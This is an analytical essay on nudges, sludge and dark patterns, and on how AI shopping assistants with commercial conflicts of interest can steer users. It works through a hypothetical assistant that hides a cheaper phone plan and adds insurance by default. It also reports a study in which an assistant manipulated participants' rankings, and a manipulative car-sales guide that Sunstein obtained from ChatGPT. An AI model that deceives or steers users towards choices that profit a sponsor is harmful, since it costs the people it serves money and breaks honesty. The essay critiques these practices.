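# Sludge, dark patterns and commercial conflicts of interest in AI assistants that nudge

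## What is the difference between a nudge, sludge and a dark pattern?

Choice architecture is the way a situation presents options to the person choosing: their order, their wording, the effort each one takes, and the default, which is what happens if the person does nothing. The term comes from behavioural economics, the study of how real people's decisions differ from those of a perfectly rational chooser. Shops, government forms and websites all have a choice architecture. So do AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Amazon's Alexa, and people now ask them which insurance to buy or which flight to take. The company behind an assistant may earn more from some of its users' choices than from others, so it matters how the company sets the order, wording and defaults. "Nudge", "sludge" and "dark pattern" are the usual names for different ways of doing this, and writers use all three rather loosely.

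### Nudges

Richard Thaler, an economist, and Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, popularised the term "nudge" with their 2008 book of that name. They define a nudge as any aspect of choice architecture that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding an option or significantly changing people's economic incentives, and it must be easy and cheap to avoid. Putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria is a nudge, but banning junk food is not. In McKinsey's *Much anew about ‘nudging’* (2021), an interview with both men, Sunstein gives the example of free school meals in the United States. Many poor children had a legal right to the meals but didn't get them because their parents never completed the sign-up. The government then enrolled eligible children automatically, which left their entitlement the same but changed what happened if their parents did nothing. Sunstein says 15 million children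 now get the meals as a result.

Thaler and Sunstein wanted designers to use nudges to make people better off, as judged by themselves, a programme they call libertarian paternalism. But the definition of a nudge doesn't require this. An online shop that pre-selects express delivery is also nudging, because it changes behaviour predictably, forbids nothing and leaves the box easy to untick. Thaler told McKinsey that he had spent thirteen years signing copies of the book with the words "Nudge for good", as a plea, and Sunstein (2019) accepts in *Sludge and Ordeals* that nudges can be for good or for bad. So the word "nudge" describes a technique, whether or not it helps the person being nudged.

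### The dispute over sludge

"Sludge" has a messier history. Thaler popularised the term in 2018 with "Nudge, Not Sludge", a short editorial in *Science* whose examples include tax forms and refunds that customers must claim by post. He told Quartz, for *Sludge takes nudge theory to new manipulative levels*, that sludge is marked by "friction and bad intentions". But he does not seem to be strict about the friction. Newall (2022), in *What is sludge?*, a review of the competing definitions, points out that the editorial also counts Bernie Madoff's Ponzi scheme as sludge. That scheme did not rely on tedious forms to take investors' money.

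Sunstein defines sludge as friction, but his position on whether it has to be bad has shifted. In 2019 he applied the word to any friction, large or small, that people meet when they want to go one way or another, and said it could be good or bad. His book *Sludge* (2021) is mostly about needless friction ("I am here mostly to bury sludge, not to praise it"), though Newall notes that one chapter covers sludge that leaves people better off. In *Scarcity and Attention*, Sunstein (2025) limits the word to "excessive or unjustified frictions" and calls sludge a form of manipulation.

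Others include harm in the definition. Shahab and Lades (2021), in *Sludge and transaction costs*, apply the word to friction that makes it harder for people to take decisions that would increase their welfare. Mills, whose 2020 proposal Newall also reviews, instead treats nudge and sludge as mirror images, so a supermarket that makes healthy food easier to reach also creates sludge for everything else. Mills then adds two terms, "Pareto" for nudges and sludge that benefit the person and "rent-seeking" for those that do not, and the moral distinction rests mostly on these terms.

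Newall thinks that how sludge is defined matters outside the journals, and his best example comes from online gambling. Gambling sites let customers cap their own monthly deposits, and the Behavioural Insights Team, a group originally set up by the British government to apply behavioural research, found menus that suggested caps as high as £100,000. When the team replaced the menu with an empty box, the average cap that gamblers chose fell by 40%. The menu created no friction, so it counts as sludge under Thaler's looser definition but not under one that requires friction. Newall would like "sludge" to cover every technique that leaves people worse off by their own judgment.

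That is a fair argument for one broad word, but "dark pattern" already covers harmful designs that involve no friction, and merging the two terms would lose a useful distinction. From here on, sludge means friction that makes it harder for people to get what they want and serves the company imposing it, unless the context gives another purpose. Sludge does not require bad intentions. Shahab and Lades describe how paperwork requirements accumulate over the years without anyone planning the result, and how experts overlook obstacles that trip up everyone else. A cancellation page can get longer in the same way, and it wastes customers' time even if nobody intended it to.

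Friction can also protect people. The standard example is the cooling-off period, a compulsory wait between a decision and its effect. California makes gun buyers wait ten days, and in Massachusetts a divorce becomes final only 90 days after the judgment. Sunstein defends such delays because they give people time to reflect before acting on impulse. He cites Wie and Kim's study of South Korea's waiting period for divorce, which found that couples who blamed personality differences or money trouble responded to the delay. It had no significant effect on the divorce rate where the cause was dishonesty, abuse or conflict with other relatives. The wait seems to have led some couples to reconsider without changing more settled decisions.

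An "are you sure?" prompt can be helpful or sludge, depending on how it is used. Most people are glad to see one before a program deletes a file, but the same prompt is sludge when it appears for the fourth time as they try to cancel a subscription. A footnote in *Sludge and transaction costs* makes the same distinction. It does not count friction that serves self-control, privacy or security as sludge, because such friction is not excessive.

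### Dark patterns

The term "dark pattern" comes from web design. In *Dark Patterns*, a blog post asking fellow designers for examples, Brignull (2010) described designs made with care and a sound grasp of psychology to trick users into things they would not otherwise have done. He contrasted these with the laziness or error that people usually blame for bad design. His examples included budget airlines that slipped insurance into customers' baskets and mailing lists that required a long-forgotten password to unsubscribe. He excluded plain scams because he was interested in tricks used in otherwise respectable products.

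In *Part 1* of his later book, *Deceptive Patterns*, Brignull says he now prefers the term "deceptive pattern", and he analyses a sign-up form that *Wired* magazine used in 2010. The form had four rows of boxes. Users ticked the first row to accept marketing messages and the second to refuse them, and the third and fourth rows alternated in the same way. Every sentence on the form was accurate, but a reader in a hurry would still get at least one row wrong. Legal definitions depend more on the effect on the user than on the designer's intent. The European Union's Digital Services Act, for example, covers practices that distort people's choices "either on purpose or in effect". There is no generally agreed definition. Here, a dark pattern means a design that deceives, pressures or obstructs users into choices that benefit the designer.

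The three terms therefore overlap. The forgotten password is both sludge and a dark pattern, because it obstructs. The insurance in the basket is a dark pattern but not sludge, because it makes the bad outcome effortless. Nobody can tell from the technique alone whether a design is helpful or harmful. The insurance and the school-meals programme both use a default that applies unless somebody objects. Newall finds the same pairing in social information. A household that learns how much energy its neighbours use may save money, and a traveller who reads that a hotel is filling up fast may book in a hurry, which benefits the booking site.

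### A test for telling them apart

Something else has to do the sorting. Sunstein told McKinsey that nudges should be transparent, should be in the interests of the people they steer and should fit those people's values; the original definition adds that they must be easy to avoid. Those conditions reduce to three questions about any design:

1. Whom does it benefit?
2. Would users endorse it if they understood it?
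3. How hard is it to avoid?

A design often benefits both the company and the user. A commission on the product that suits the user best, for example, does the user no harm. A useful test is whether the design would look the same if the company earned the same from every choice. Endorsement is a stricter standard than satisfaction, because a user who is happy with a recommendation may feel differently after learning why it came first. To avoid a design's influence, the user must notice that there is something to refuse as well as make the effort to refuse it. When a default is well hidden, noticing it can be nearly all of the difficulty.

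The answers have to be weighed together rather than simply added up to a score. A cooling-off period is deliberately hard to avoid, but it is still acceptable if it benefits the people who wait and most of them would want it. There is very little to justify a design that benefits the company and is hard to avoid.

### How an assistant shapes a choice

A shopping website shows its customer a page of products. An assistant replies with a few sentences, and whatever those sentences leave out, the user may never learn about. In *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making* (2025), the point is that the user of such a system depends on it twice over, for the background information and for the list of alternatives. The assistant's means of influence are these:

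- It selects the options to mention and leaves the others out.
- It puts them in an order, and the user may stop at the first that will do.
- It frames them, for instance by comparing prices per month or over the whole contract.
- It asks follow-up questions, which steer the conversation towards some needs and can make one path longer than another.
- It acts by default, as when it fills a basket or renews a booking unless the user objects.

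Speech restricts users further. De Conca (2023), in *The present looks nothing like the Jetsons*, an analysis of voice assistants under European law, notes that a listener cannot skim ahead or reread. When a user asks Alexa to buy something, it begins with an "Amazon's choice" product, which Amazon selects at its sole discretion, and the user hears only a spoken description of the offer.

These means can serve the user or somebody else's plan. *Self++* (2026), a design framework for assistants in virtual and augmented reality, would have the AI make options that fit the user's goals easier to notice and compare, provided that the system discloses that it produced the highlighting and why, and that the user can turn it down or off. In the experiment reported in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an assistant argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned to it in advance, regardless of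 the participant's own ranking. It set anchors, compared selectively, framed the criteria to suit its case and repeated its reasons. When it also drew on participants' personal context, their rankings moved towards its own, even though they noticed the personalisation. That is some reason to put the question about endorsement in terms of understanding, since a user can notice that an assistant is tailoring its replies without knowing the purpose.

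Often more than one company is involved in an assistant's reply. The provider is the company that builds or runs the assistant and earns money from it, as Amazon does with Alexa. A deployer is a business that uses another company's model in its own service, such as a travel site whose chat window runs on an AI laboratory's model. The provider can shape the advice through training, and the deployer can shape it through the instructions it adds. Users may not know which companies they are dealing with. De Conca cites research suggesting that owners of smart speakers are sometimes unaware that third parties run some of the speakers' apps.

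### One request, three replies

Suppose a woman asks the assistant on a price-comparison site for a cheap phone plan. She owns her phone and uses about 6 gigabytes of data a month. One plan offers 10 gigabytes for $12 a month, and she could cancel at any time. Another offers 60 gigabytes for $30 a month on a two-year contract, and its network pays the site a commission. The site is the deployer, and the model comes from another company.

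In a helpful nudge, the assistant puts the $12 plan first and explains that it covers her usage with room to spare. It mentions the larger plan in case she expects to stream a lot of video away from home, offers the full list, and orders nothing until she confirms. She benefits from this ordering and would endorse the reason for it, which the reply already gives. If she disagrees, she can ask for the other plan in a few words.

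The sludgy reply describes both plans truthfully. The $30 plan comes with a link that completes the order in one step. For the $12 plan, the assistant asks for a copy of her current bill, then asks why she wants a small allowance, and finally gives her a phone number that is answered only on weekday mornings. The extra steps benefit the site, which earns its commission when people give up on the $12 plan. She would not endorse these steps if she knew the order didn't need them. She can still get the plan she wants, but it will take her perhaps an hour. If the assistant had asked for her postcode to check that the network reaches her home, that would also have slowed her down, but she would have welcomed the question.

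The deceptive reply is the quickest of the three. It recommends the $30 plan as excellent value at 50 cents a gigabyte, does not mention the $12 plan, and adds phone insurance to the order unless she objects. The 50-cent figure is correct, and the $12 plan does cost more per gigabyte, at $1.20. But she will use only 6 gigabytes, so each one she uses costs her $5 on the $30 plan and $2 on the $12 plan. Over two years, she pays $432 more before the insurance. The site benefits, and she would be unlikely to endorse the comparison if she saw that total. The offer looks easy to avoid because she can say no in one word, but she has no reason to refuse unless she knows that the $12 plan exists, which is what she had asked the assistant to tell her.

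## Why does libertarian paternalism depend on a well-meaning designer?

In the phone-plan example, the helpful and deceptive replies used the same tools but benefited different parties. Libertarian paternalism is the best-known defence of using such tools. Its founders wrote more about how the tools work than about the motives of whoever uses them.

### The argument, step by step

Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, describe the director of a cafeteria who notices that customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. She has to put something first. She could pick the order that leaves customers best off, pick at random, try to make them as obese as possible, or give them what she thinks they would choose on their own. Sunstein and Thaler doubt that anyone would defend the random order or the fattening one. Copying the customers' own choices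 is hard because many have no settled preference until they see the line, so the remaining option is the order that leaves them best off.

In general form, the argument has five steps:

1. Some choice architecture is unavoidable. Something has to come first, and something has to happen to people who do nothing.
2. People make predictable mistakes, judged by their own goals.
3. A designer who understands those mistakes can steer more people towards what they would judge better for themselves.
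4. Anyone who disagrees can opt out at little cost.
5. So the designer may steer.

The evidence for steps 2 and 3 is good. Sunstein and Thaler describe a study in which employees compared three unlabelled retirement portfolios: their own, one matching their colleagues' average choices, and one matching the median. Only 20% preferred their own to the median one. In another study, initial enrolment in a retirement savings plan rose from 49% to 86% when the employer signed people up automatically and let them opt out.

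### Two unstated conditions

To get from what a designer can do (step 3) to what a designer is permitted to do (step 5), the argument needs the benevolence premise, the assumption that whoever designs the choice aims at the chooser's welfare. Sunstein and Thaler include this aim in their definition, under which a policy is paternalistic if it tries to influence choices "in a way that will make choosers better off". By that definition, a company that steers customers towards its most profitable product isn't practising libertarian paternalism, and it can't claim the same justification just because its defaults look like the ones in their article.

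The argument also depends on the designer knowing what people would consider better, which is difficult when people differ. *Brave New World*, Sunstein's (2024) paper on AI and paternalism, gives the example of calorie labels, which seem to affect people without self-control problems more than the people they are supposed to help. Sunstein cites Rizzo and Whitman's book *Escaping Paternalism* (2020) for a similar worry that algorithms may have too little information about the tastes and values of the particular person choosing.

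The argument needs a designer who is both knowledgeable and benevolent. A benevolent designer who doesn't know enough to carry out step 3 will steer some people wrongly despite wanting to help. If the designer is knowledgeable but not benevolent, they can carry out step 3 but have no particular reason to, and they can exploit the predictable mistakes in step 2 instead. The first two steps are still true, since a default is still unavoidable and people still make mistakes, but the user's only remaining protection is the easy opt-out in step 4.

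The cafeteria example makes it easy to miss that libertarian paternalism depends on a well-meaning designer. None of the example's four directors puts the most profitable dishes first, as one might expect a business to do. An essay in The New York Review of Books calls advertisers and salespeople "professional nudgers" who get people to choose in ways that benefit the seller. Sunstein and Thaler expect a cafeteria whose food people dislike to lose business to competitors, but they concede that competition often leaves the director plenty of discretion.

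### A designer with mixed motives

Few companies are indifferent to their users, and few care about nothing else, so it is more realistic to treat benevolence as a matter of degree. Suppose an assistant has to preselect one of two options. Option A is worth 100 to the user and 5 to the provider. Option B is worth 60 to the user and 25 to the provider. The designer gives weight *w* to the user's benefit and 1 − *w* to the provider's, so a *w* of 1 is pure benevolence and a *w* of 0 is pure self-interest. The designer makes A the default if

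100*w* + 5(1 − *w*) > 60*w* + 25(1 − *w*)

which simplifies to 40*w* > 20(1 − *w*), or *w* > 1/3. The 40 is what the user loses by getting B, and the 20 is what the provider gains. In general, the designer chooses the user's better option only if *w* is greater than the provider's gain divided by the sum of that gain and the user's loss.

Now suppose that 80% of users keep whatever default they are given, and the other 20% switch to A without any trouble. If the designer makes B the default, the average user loses 0.8 × 40 = 32, even though the designer has not removed any option or made one more expensive. The provider earns an average of 21 per user instead of 5, a gain of 16.

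If the seller of B raises its commission so that B is worth 85 to the provider, the provider's gain from B becomes 80 and the threshold rises from one third to two thirds. A designer who gives equal weight to the user and the provider would protect the user at the old commission but not at the new one, despite caring about users as much as before. With a language model, researchers can test for something like *w* directly, by giving the model a sponsor and seeing whether it favours the sponsor or the user.

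### Why a cheap opt-out protects so little

In the model, an easy opt-out limits the harm to users but doesn't give the designer a reason to set a better default. The share of users who keep the default multiplies both the user's loss and the provider's gain, so it drops out of the designer's comparison. If only 10% of users kept the default, the average loss across all users under B would be 4 instead of 32, but any designer with a *w* below one third would still prefer B. The exception is when a bad default also does the provider some harm, such as bad publicity, that doesn't depend on how many users keep it. If few enough do, the provider's gain might be too small to justify that harm.

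Many people keep the default, and nudges would achieve little if they didn't. The same inertia keeps people in bad defaults, as research on automatic enrolment, one of the best-known successes of nudging, shows. At one employer that Sunstein and Thaler discuss, the automatic scheme set contributions at 3% of pay and put all the money into a money market fund, a low-risk investment with low returns. Among employees hired before the change, fewer than 1% had chosen that contribution rate, and fewer than 1% had put everything into that fund. Under automatic enrolment, a majority kept the rate and a substantial majority kept the fund. Sunstein lists enrolling workers in money market accounts among the ways an automated adviser might serve them badly.

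Car insurance provides a natural experiment on defaults. New Jersey's default policy had a lower premium and no right to sue, while Pennsylvania's had a higher premium and a full right to sue. Drivers in both states could switch. About 20% of New Jersey drivers ended up with the full right to sue, compared with 75% in Pennsylvania. Sunstein and Thaler see no reason to think the two populations wanted different things. If they are right, the default determined the coverage of about 55 in every 100 drivers. Unless those drivers were indifferent, one of the two states gave them the worse policy.

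Neither the employer nor the two states seem to have been exploiting anyone. But inertia favours whatever option the designer picks, and a designer who wants to exploit it can read the same studies as one who wants to help.

### What personal data adds

AI could do a lot to meet the knowledge condition. Sunstein calls the relevant tool a "choice engine," which takes some information about a person and their preferences and returns a recommendation or a short list. He told ChatGPT that he lived in a suburban house and liked large dogs, and he thought its list of eight breeds was excellent. Unlike a label or a tax, which treats everyone alike, a choice engine could find out who needs help and what kind. In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) argues that choice engines "authorized or required by law" could make up for bias and missing information while respecting people's autonomy and dignity. According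 to Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a critical essay on that paper, the reasoning is that the classical liberal case for free choice assumes that the chooser knows best, and AI may come to know better.

Libertarian paternalism assumes a well-meaning designer, and more depends on that assumption when an AI assistant knows its user's habits. This knowledge does not make the designer any more likely to mean well. If an assistant has learned that a user always takes the first suggestion and rarely works out the total cost of a contract, its designer can use that to save the user money or to sell the user a worse contract. Sunstein tried the harmful use by asking ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling an expensive car. It suggested showing customers a much more expensive car first, quoting the monthly payment instead of the full price, and adding a decoy option to make the target car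 look better. He called the result "not a bad start" towards a highly manipulative choice engine. The guide was generic, but a seller with personal data could pick the techniques most likely to work on each buyer.

The legal scholar Yeung (2016) named this kind of steering in *‘Hypernudge’*. A hypernudge is a nudge that uses a continuous flow of data to adjust to the individual. She contrasts a speed hump, which is the same for everyone, including ambulances, with Google Maps, which lets the driver ignore any instruction and then recalculates the route from wherever the driver has gone. In such a system, each response helps shape the next suggestion, trends across all users affect what each one sees, and the company can keep the data for other purposes.

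A user who opts out of a hypernudge gives the designer information to use in the next attempt, whereas a driver who avoids a speed hump by taking another road leaves the hump unchanged. Yeung's argument is conceptual, and she calls hypernudges extraordinarily powerful without measuring their effect. She was writing about search engines and news feeds, before people took advice from chatbots, but her description of the feedback loop fits an assistant that remembers its users' conversations.

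Personal data can also hide the harm. Suppose the provider in the model can predict who will keep a default. It gives B to the 80% who will accept it and A to the 20% who would have switched. The average loss is still 32, but nobody opts out. Sunstein and Thaler suggest that a designer who cannot measure welfare directly should prefer the default that the fewest people reject. This rule of thumb works in the model when everyone gets the same default, because 20% reject B and nobody rejects A. It fails when defaults are personalised, because nobody rejects their default whether the designer is helping users or exploiting them.

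### The safeguards Thaler and Sunstein offer

In their 2003 article, Sunstein and Thaler accept that planners are human and may give in to "objectionable pressures". They reply that somebody has to set the default anyway, and that the right to opt out is a strong safeguard against "ill-considered or ill-motivated plans". They are mainly answering people who distrust government, since they expect many libertarians to accept steering by private firms. But the article also argues at length that people tend to stay with defaults, which casts doubt on the opt-out safeguard.

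In their 2008 book *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein add a second safeguard, which the philosopher John Rawls called the publicity principle. Under it, a government should not choose a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend publicly to its citizens. Part of their reason is practical, since a government that breaks the rule risks serious embarrassment if the policy becomes known. The principle is about governments, but it extends naturally to companies. The site in the phone-plan example would not want to tell its customer that it had left out the $12 plan because the other network pays a commission.

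However, a company can publicly defend many practices if it describes them only in general terms. Yeung imagines a social network that tilts its news feed towards the political candidates it favours, and asks whether a notice could make this acceptable. She thinks telling users that the feed's algorithm promotes the company's commercial success would not be enough. A franker notice might do better, but few people would read it. She cites an estimate that reading every online privacy policy one accepts would take 244 hours a year. *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* argues that satisfying the publicity principle does not necessarily make a nudge acceptable. For an AI assistant, the principle would be more effective if it covered each recommendation as well as the general policy. The provider would then have to be willing to say, next to a suggestion, that it comes first because the seller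 pays for the placement.

Sunstein is more direct about private designers in his work on AI. He writes that a choice engine for retirement savings might be "fiendish", meaning that it helps the plan's provider and not the workers, and that the people who design such systems might want to take users' money or time. To address this, he wants governments to update consumer protection law for AI, and he suggests restrictions on hidden fees and on dominated options, which are worse than an available alternative in every respect that matters.

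These rules would catch some of the worst cases, but many self-serving recommendations would pass. The $30 phone plan is not a dominated option, because it includes more data than the $12 plan, and it is a bad choice only for someone who needs so little data. A regulator can ban products that suit nobody far more easily than it can stop an assistant from recommending a decent product to the wrong person.

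### Glaeser's objection

Glaeser (2006) argues in *Paternalism and Psychology* that the number of mistakes people make depends on incentives. They make more errors when somebody profits from misleading them, when persuading them takes few resources and when they have little reason to find out the truth. Some of his evidence comes from variations on a conformity experiment in which people agree with a group that a shorter line is the longer one. When the task was easy, raising the stakes cut conformity by half.

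Glaeser's criticism is aimed mainly at government. In one of his models, a firm can persuade a single official more cheaply than it can persuade millions of consumers, so the official is more likely to get things wrong, and it is better to let consumers decide. An assistant with millions of users changes that comparison. If a seller can pay the provider to favour its product, it no longer has to win over users one at a time. The provider is then in much the same position as the official, although it may lose customers if they find out. Glaeser's reasoning is therefore an argument against concentrating advice in the hands of anyone sellers can pay, whether public or private.

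Glaeser agrees that soft paternalism is generally less damaging than bans and taxes, but he thinks it can mislead people just as easily and is harder to monitor. Anyone can look up the rate of a cigarette tax, but it is difficult to say when the wording of a message has gone too far. This is harder still with an assistant, which words its replies differently for each user and delivers them in private. Glaeser suggests rules that keep paternalism, soft or hard, out of areas where some party has an extremely strong incentive to skew people's beliefs. Shopping advice that sellers pay for would be an obvious candidate.

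### Does it matter that no design is neutral?

A provider has to put something first, so it might argue that it makes no sense to blame it for influencing people. Sunstein and Thaler point out that employers can't avoid choosing a default either, since no law of nature requires that an employee who fills in no form save nothing.

Sunstein and Thaler call paternalism unavoidable "in the form of an intervention that affects what people choose". But their own definition also requires an attempt to make choosers better off, and a designer can influence choices without attempting that. Using the word "paternalism" for influence alone helps to hide this gap. An essay in Cato Unbound makes the related complaint that people tend to accept a situation as others describe it, and that the new paternalists exploit this tendency by presenting paternalism as inevitable. *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*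 argues that a designer who intervenes on purpose takes on responsibilities that an accidental arrangement does not create.

No design is neutral, but some also leave less room for the designer's interests than others. If the provider in the model picked its default by tossing a coin, the average user would lose 16, half of what they lose when the provider chooses in its own interest. Sunstein and Thaler were right to dismiss a random cafeteria line when the director knows her customers and wants them to do well, but it is a much more attractive alternative when suppliers pay her. Requiring people to choose for themselves also protects them against a bad default, though it gives up some of the benefit of a good one. In the savings research, it produced more enrolment than waiting for people to sign up but less than automatic enrolment.

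### Are partly aligned motives enough?

The other reply is that the designer doesn't have to be perfectly well-meaning. This is true in the original example, where a designer with a *w* of 0.4 picks the same default as one with a *w* of 1. But a partly well-meaning designer protects users least when their loss is small compared with the provider's gain. If a recommendation leaves the user 5 worse off and earns the provider an extra 20, the designer has to give the user a weight of more than 0.8 to reject it.

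A third option shows what this means in practice. Suppose option C is worth 90 to the user and 20 to the provider.

| Option | Worth to user | Worth to provider | Designer picks it when *w* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 5 | above 0.6 |
| C | 90 | 20 | between about 0.14 and 0.6 |
| B | 60 | 25 | below about 0.14 |

When C is available, a designer who weighs the two sides equally picks it over A. If 80% of users keep the default, the average user loses 8 as a result. Few people would complain about C, because it is nearly as good as the best recommendation. By Glaeser's reasoning, users will put the least effort into checking such cases because they have so little to gain from it. A partly aligned assistant may therefore be quite safe on decisions where bad advice would be ruinous, but still leave its users slightly worse off on purchase after purchase.

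A designer's choice depends on the weight they give to users and on the differences in what the provider earns from each option. If A, B and C all paid the provider the same amount, any designer with a *w* above zero would choose A.

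## Does competition drive out designs that work against customers?

In the example of the assistant with three options, the provider lost nothing by steering users to a worse one. A real company might lose those users to a competitor. If enough users would notice and leave, even a company that cares only about profit has to treat them well, and it matters much less whether its designers are benevolent.

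### The case for competition

In the same example, the provider earned 20 more from option B than from option A, although A was better for the user. Suppose each user is also worth 200 to the provider in future business, and a user who gets B has a probability *q* of finding out and leaving for good. Choosing B then costs the provider an expected 200*q*, which is more than the 20 it gains if *q* is above 10%. Repeat purchases strengthen the threat of losing customers, because a regular customer has more chances to notice and more business to take elsewhere. Reputation also strengthens it, because one customer who finds out can warn others.

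Competitors have a reason to tell customers about a rival's hidden prices. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) quotes the economist Carl Shapiro's version of this argument, in which manufacturers sell a machine cheaply and overcharge for its parts. A rival could charge more for the machine and less for the parts, and tell buyers that the whole package costs less. Hiding prices should also backfire if buyers assume that any price they can't see is high. A company with moderate prices then gains by publishing them, which makes the companies that still hide theirs look worse. Eventually only the most expensive seller has a reason to hide its prices, so buyers know that hidden prices are the highest.

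### Why exposing a hidden fee may win no customers

Gabaix and Laibson agree that hiding prices would fail if all customers reasoned like this, but their model adds customers who don't think about the hidden price at all. They call a product feature "shrouded" if the seller hides it even though revealing it would cost almost nothing. One of their examples is printer ink, which can cost ten times as much as the printer over the printer's life. In research they cite, only 3% of owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought their printer.

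They explain the model with a hotel room that costs $100 to supply. Inattentive guests also buy $20 of extras, such as parking and phone calls, which cost the hotel nothing to provide. Attentive guests anticipate these charges and can avoid them by bringing a mobile phone and taking taxis, an inconvenience equivalent to losing $10. In the original example, every guest starts out inattentive. If instead 60% are inattentive and 40% are attentive, the extras bring in an average of $12 per guest, so competition pushes the room price down to $88, where the hotel just breaks even. A rival that gives the extras away has to charge $100.

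| | Hotel with hidden extras | Honest hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised price | $88 | $100 |
| Full cost to an inattentive guest | $108 | $100 |
| Full cost to an attentive guest, including nuisance | $98 | $100 |

An inattentive guest compares $88 with $100 and picks the cheaper-looking hotel, which will cost her more once she pays for extras. The honest hotel could advertise a warning about the extras, but she would then do best to stay at the cheaper-looking hotel and avoid them, for a full cost of $98. The advertisement would save her $10 and cost that hotel $20 in sales, but it would win the honest hotel no business. Neither hotel therefore has a reason to educate guests, even if advertising is free. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing".

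The result depends on how many customers are inattentive. If only 40% were, the room would cost $92 and an attentive guest would face a full cost of $102, so she would choose the honest hotel. In general, hidden fees survive when the inattentive share is larger than the cost of avoiding the fee divided by the fee. Here that ratio is $10 divided by $20, or one half. Below that share, the model's hotels reveal their prices and everyone pays $100 in total.

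The hotels with hidden extras make no unusual profit, because competition returns the extra revenue to customers as a lower room price. Thin margins are therefore poor evidence that an industry treats its customers fairly. Inattentive guests subsidise attentive ones, and the trouble attentive guests take to avoid the extras benefits nobody.

Customers do learn. Gabaix and Laibson cite research by Agarwal and colleagues showing that bank customers pay fewer add-on fees the longer they have had their accounts. But new customers keep arriving, people forget, and companies invent new fees. Consumer magazines can speed up learning, but some advisers have poor incentives. Personal finance magazines, for example, tend to recommend active investment management, which gives readers a reason to keep buying magazines.

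### The phishing equilibrium

The economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller argue more broadly in *Phishing for Phools* (2015) that if a trick is profitable, somebody will use it, and competitors who refuse will struggle to keep up. They call the result a phishing equilibrium, a stable market in which the available tricks are in use. By "phishing" they mean getting people to do things that benefit the phisherman and not the target, as the Cato Institute quotes them. A "phool" is anyone who falls for it, and ProMarket, which interviewed Shiller, notes that they include themselves. Washington Monthly's review, *The Invisible Scam* (2015), stresses that the book blames market pressure more than bad character.

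In a 2015 interview with the IMF, Akerlof gave an example involving advice from credit rating agencies, which judge how safe investments are. As finance became more competitive, agencies that gave low ratings lost business, while investors kept relying on the ratings. The agencies systematically overrated mortgage-backed securities, and the crash came when this was discovered. Competition made the advice worse because the agencies were competing for clients who wanted high ratings. An assistant that earns commissions could face the same pressure, since its provider competes for sellers as well as users.

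This shows that there is a pressure towards exploitation, but not how strong it is. *Phorced to phish*, a game-theoretic reply to the book, finds that honesty is an advantage in some circumstances. Gabaix and Laibson's threshold suggests the same, because honest sellers win when enough customers are attentive. Whether enough of them are has to be measured.

### How common are dark patterns?

If competition drove out dark patterns, they should be rare, and rarest on the most successful sites. Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Dark Patterns at Scale*. They used a program that visited about 53,000 product pages on 11,286 English-language shopping sites, put items in the basket and went on towards the checkout, saving the text at every step. Software then grouped similar phrases, and the researchers searched the groups for dark patterns.

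"Dark Patterns at Scale" found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 shopping sites, about 11% of those it examined. The most common was a message that stock was running low, which appeared on 581 sites, followed by countdown timers on 361. The researchers identified 183 sites whose patterns were deceptive, partly by revisiting sites every four hours for five days. They also found a market for dark patterns, with 22 companies supplying ready-made ones to shops.

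More popular sites were more likely to use dark patterns, so customers had evidently not abandoned the sites that used them. The patterns did not necessarily make those sites popular, since large companies may have more staff to test sales techniques.

The 11% is a minimum, because the program read only text and could not detect tricks that rely on colour or layout. Reviews by people have produced much higher figures. An international network of consumer protection authorities found dark patterns on almost 76% of the 642 subscription sites and apps it reviewed, according to Tom's Guide's *Subscription services found to use 'dark patterns' to manipulate customers*. A European study summarised by Deceptive Patterns found them on 97% of the sites and apps most popular with EU consumers. In a survey for Consumer NZ's *Online dark designs have cost New Zealanders millions*, three out of four people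 had found hidden fees at the checkout.

These figures don't show a rising trend, because the reviews covered different sites and counted different things. One pre-ticked box may be enough for a site to be counted. But if the true figure is close to 97%, a customer who wants to punish a company for using dark patterns will have trouble finding a competitor that doesn't use them.

### Do customers walk away?

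Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, tested how much dark patterns increase sales and whether people resent them. They offered American survey participants a data protection and identity theft plan, and told them only at the end that the offer was not real. One group had a plain choice between accepting and declining. A second group saw a mild dark pattern, which presented accepting as the recommended option and made refusing more awkward. A third group saw an aggressive version, which added more screens and forced waits for anyone trying to refuse.

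Slides that Strahilevitz presented to the California Privacy Protection Agency (2022) give the results:

| Design | Accepted the plan | Accepted, counting people who quit as refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Plain choice | 11% | 11% |
| Mild dark pattern | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressive dark pattern | 42% | 37% |

The gap between the two columns implies that roughly one in eight people shown the aggressive design quit. A company that lost that many visitors would still have sold more than three times as many plans as with a plain choice. The aggressive design also provoked a backlash among participants, but the mild one more than doubled sales without provoking one. Fear of losing customers might therefore deter companies from using the worst designs but not the milder ones. But the experiment involved a single offer, so it can't show how many customers a company would lose over several years.

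Customers may also trust a company too much because they know its name. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) had people install a browser extension that randomly varied the design of the cookie requests they saw. Hiding the options behind an extra click had the largest effect, while purely visual tricks had less effect. Larger and better-known companies got moderately higher consent rates. A good reputation should give a company something to lose, but in this study it also made people more willing to consent.

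### Revenue from forgotten subscriptions

Subscriptions offer a better test of what happens over time, because the customer can leave every month. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, studied ten popular services using records from a large American payment card network. When a bank replaces a card, the subscriber usually has to give the service the new details or the subscription lapses. The service and its price stay the same, but doing nothing now ends the subscription.

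The share of original subscribers still paying fell by about 2 percentage points in an ordinary month and by about 8 points a month around a card replacement. Spending on the accounts soon returned almost to its old level, so people had not simply moved their spending to other cards.

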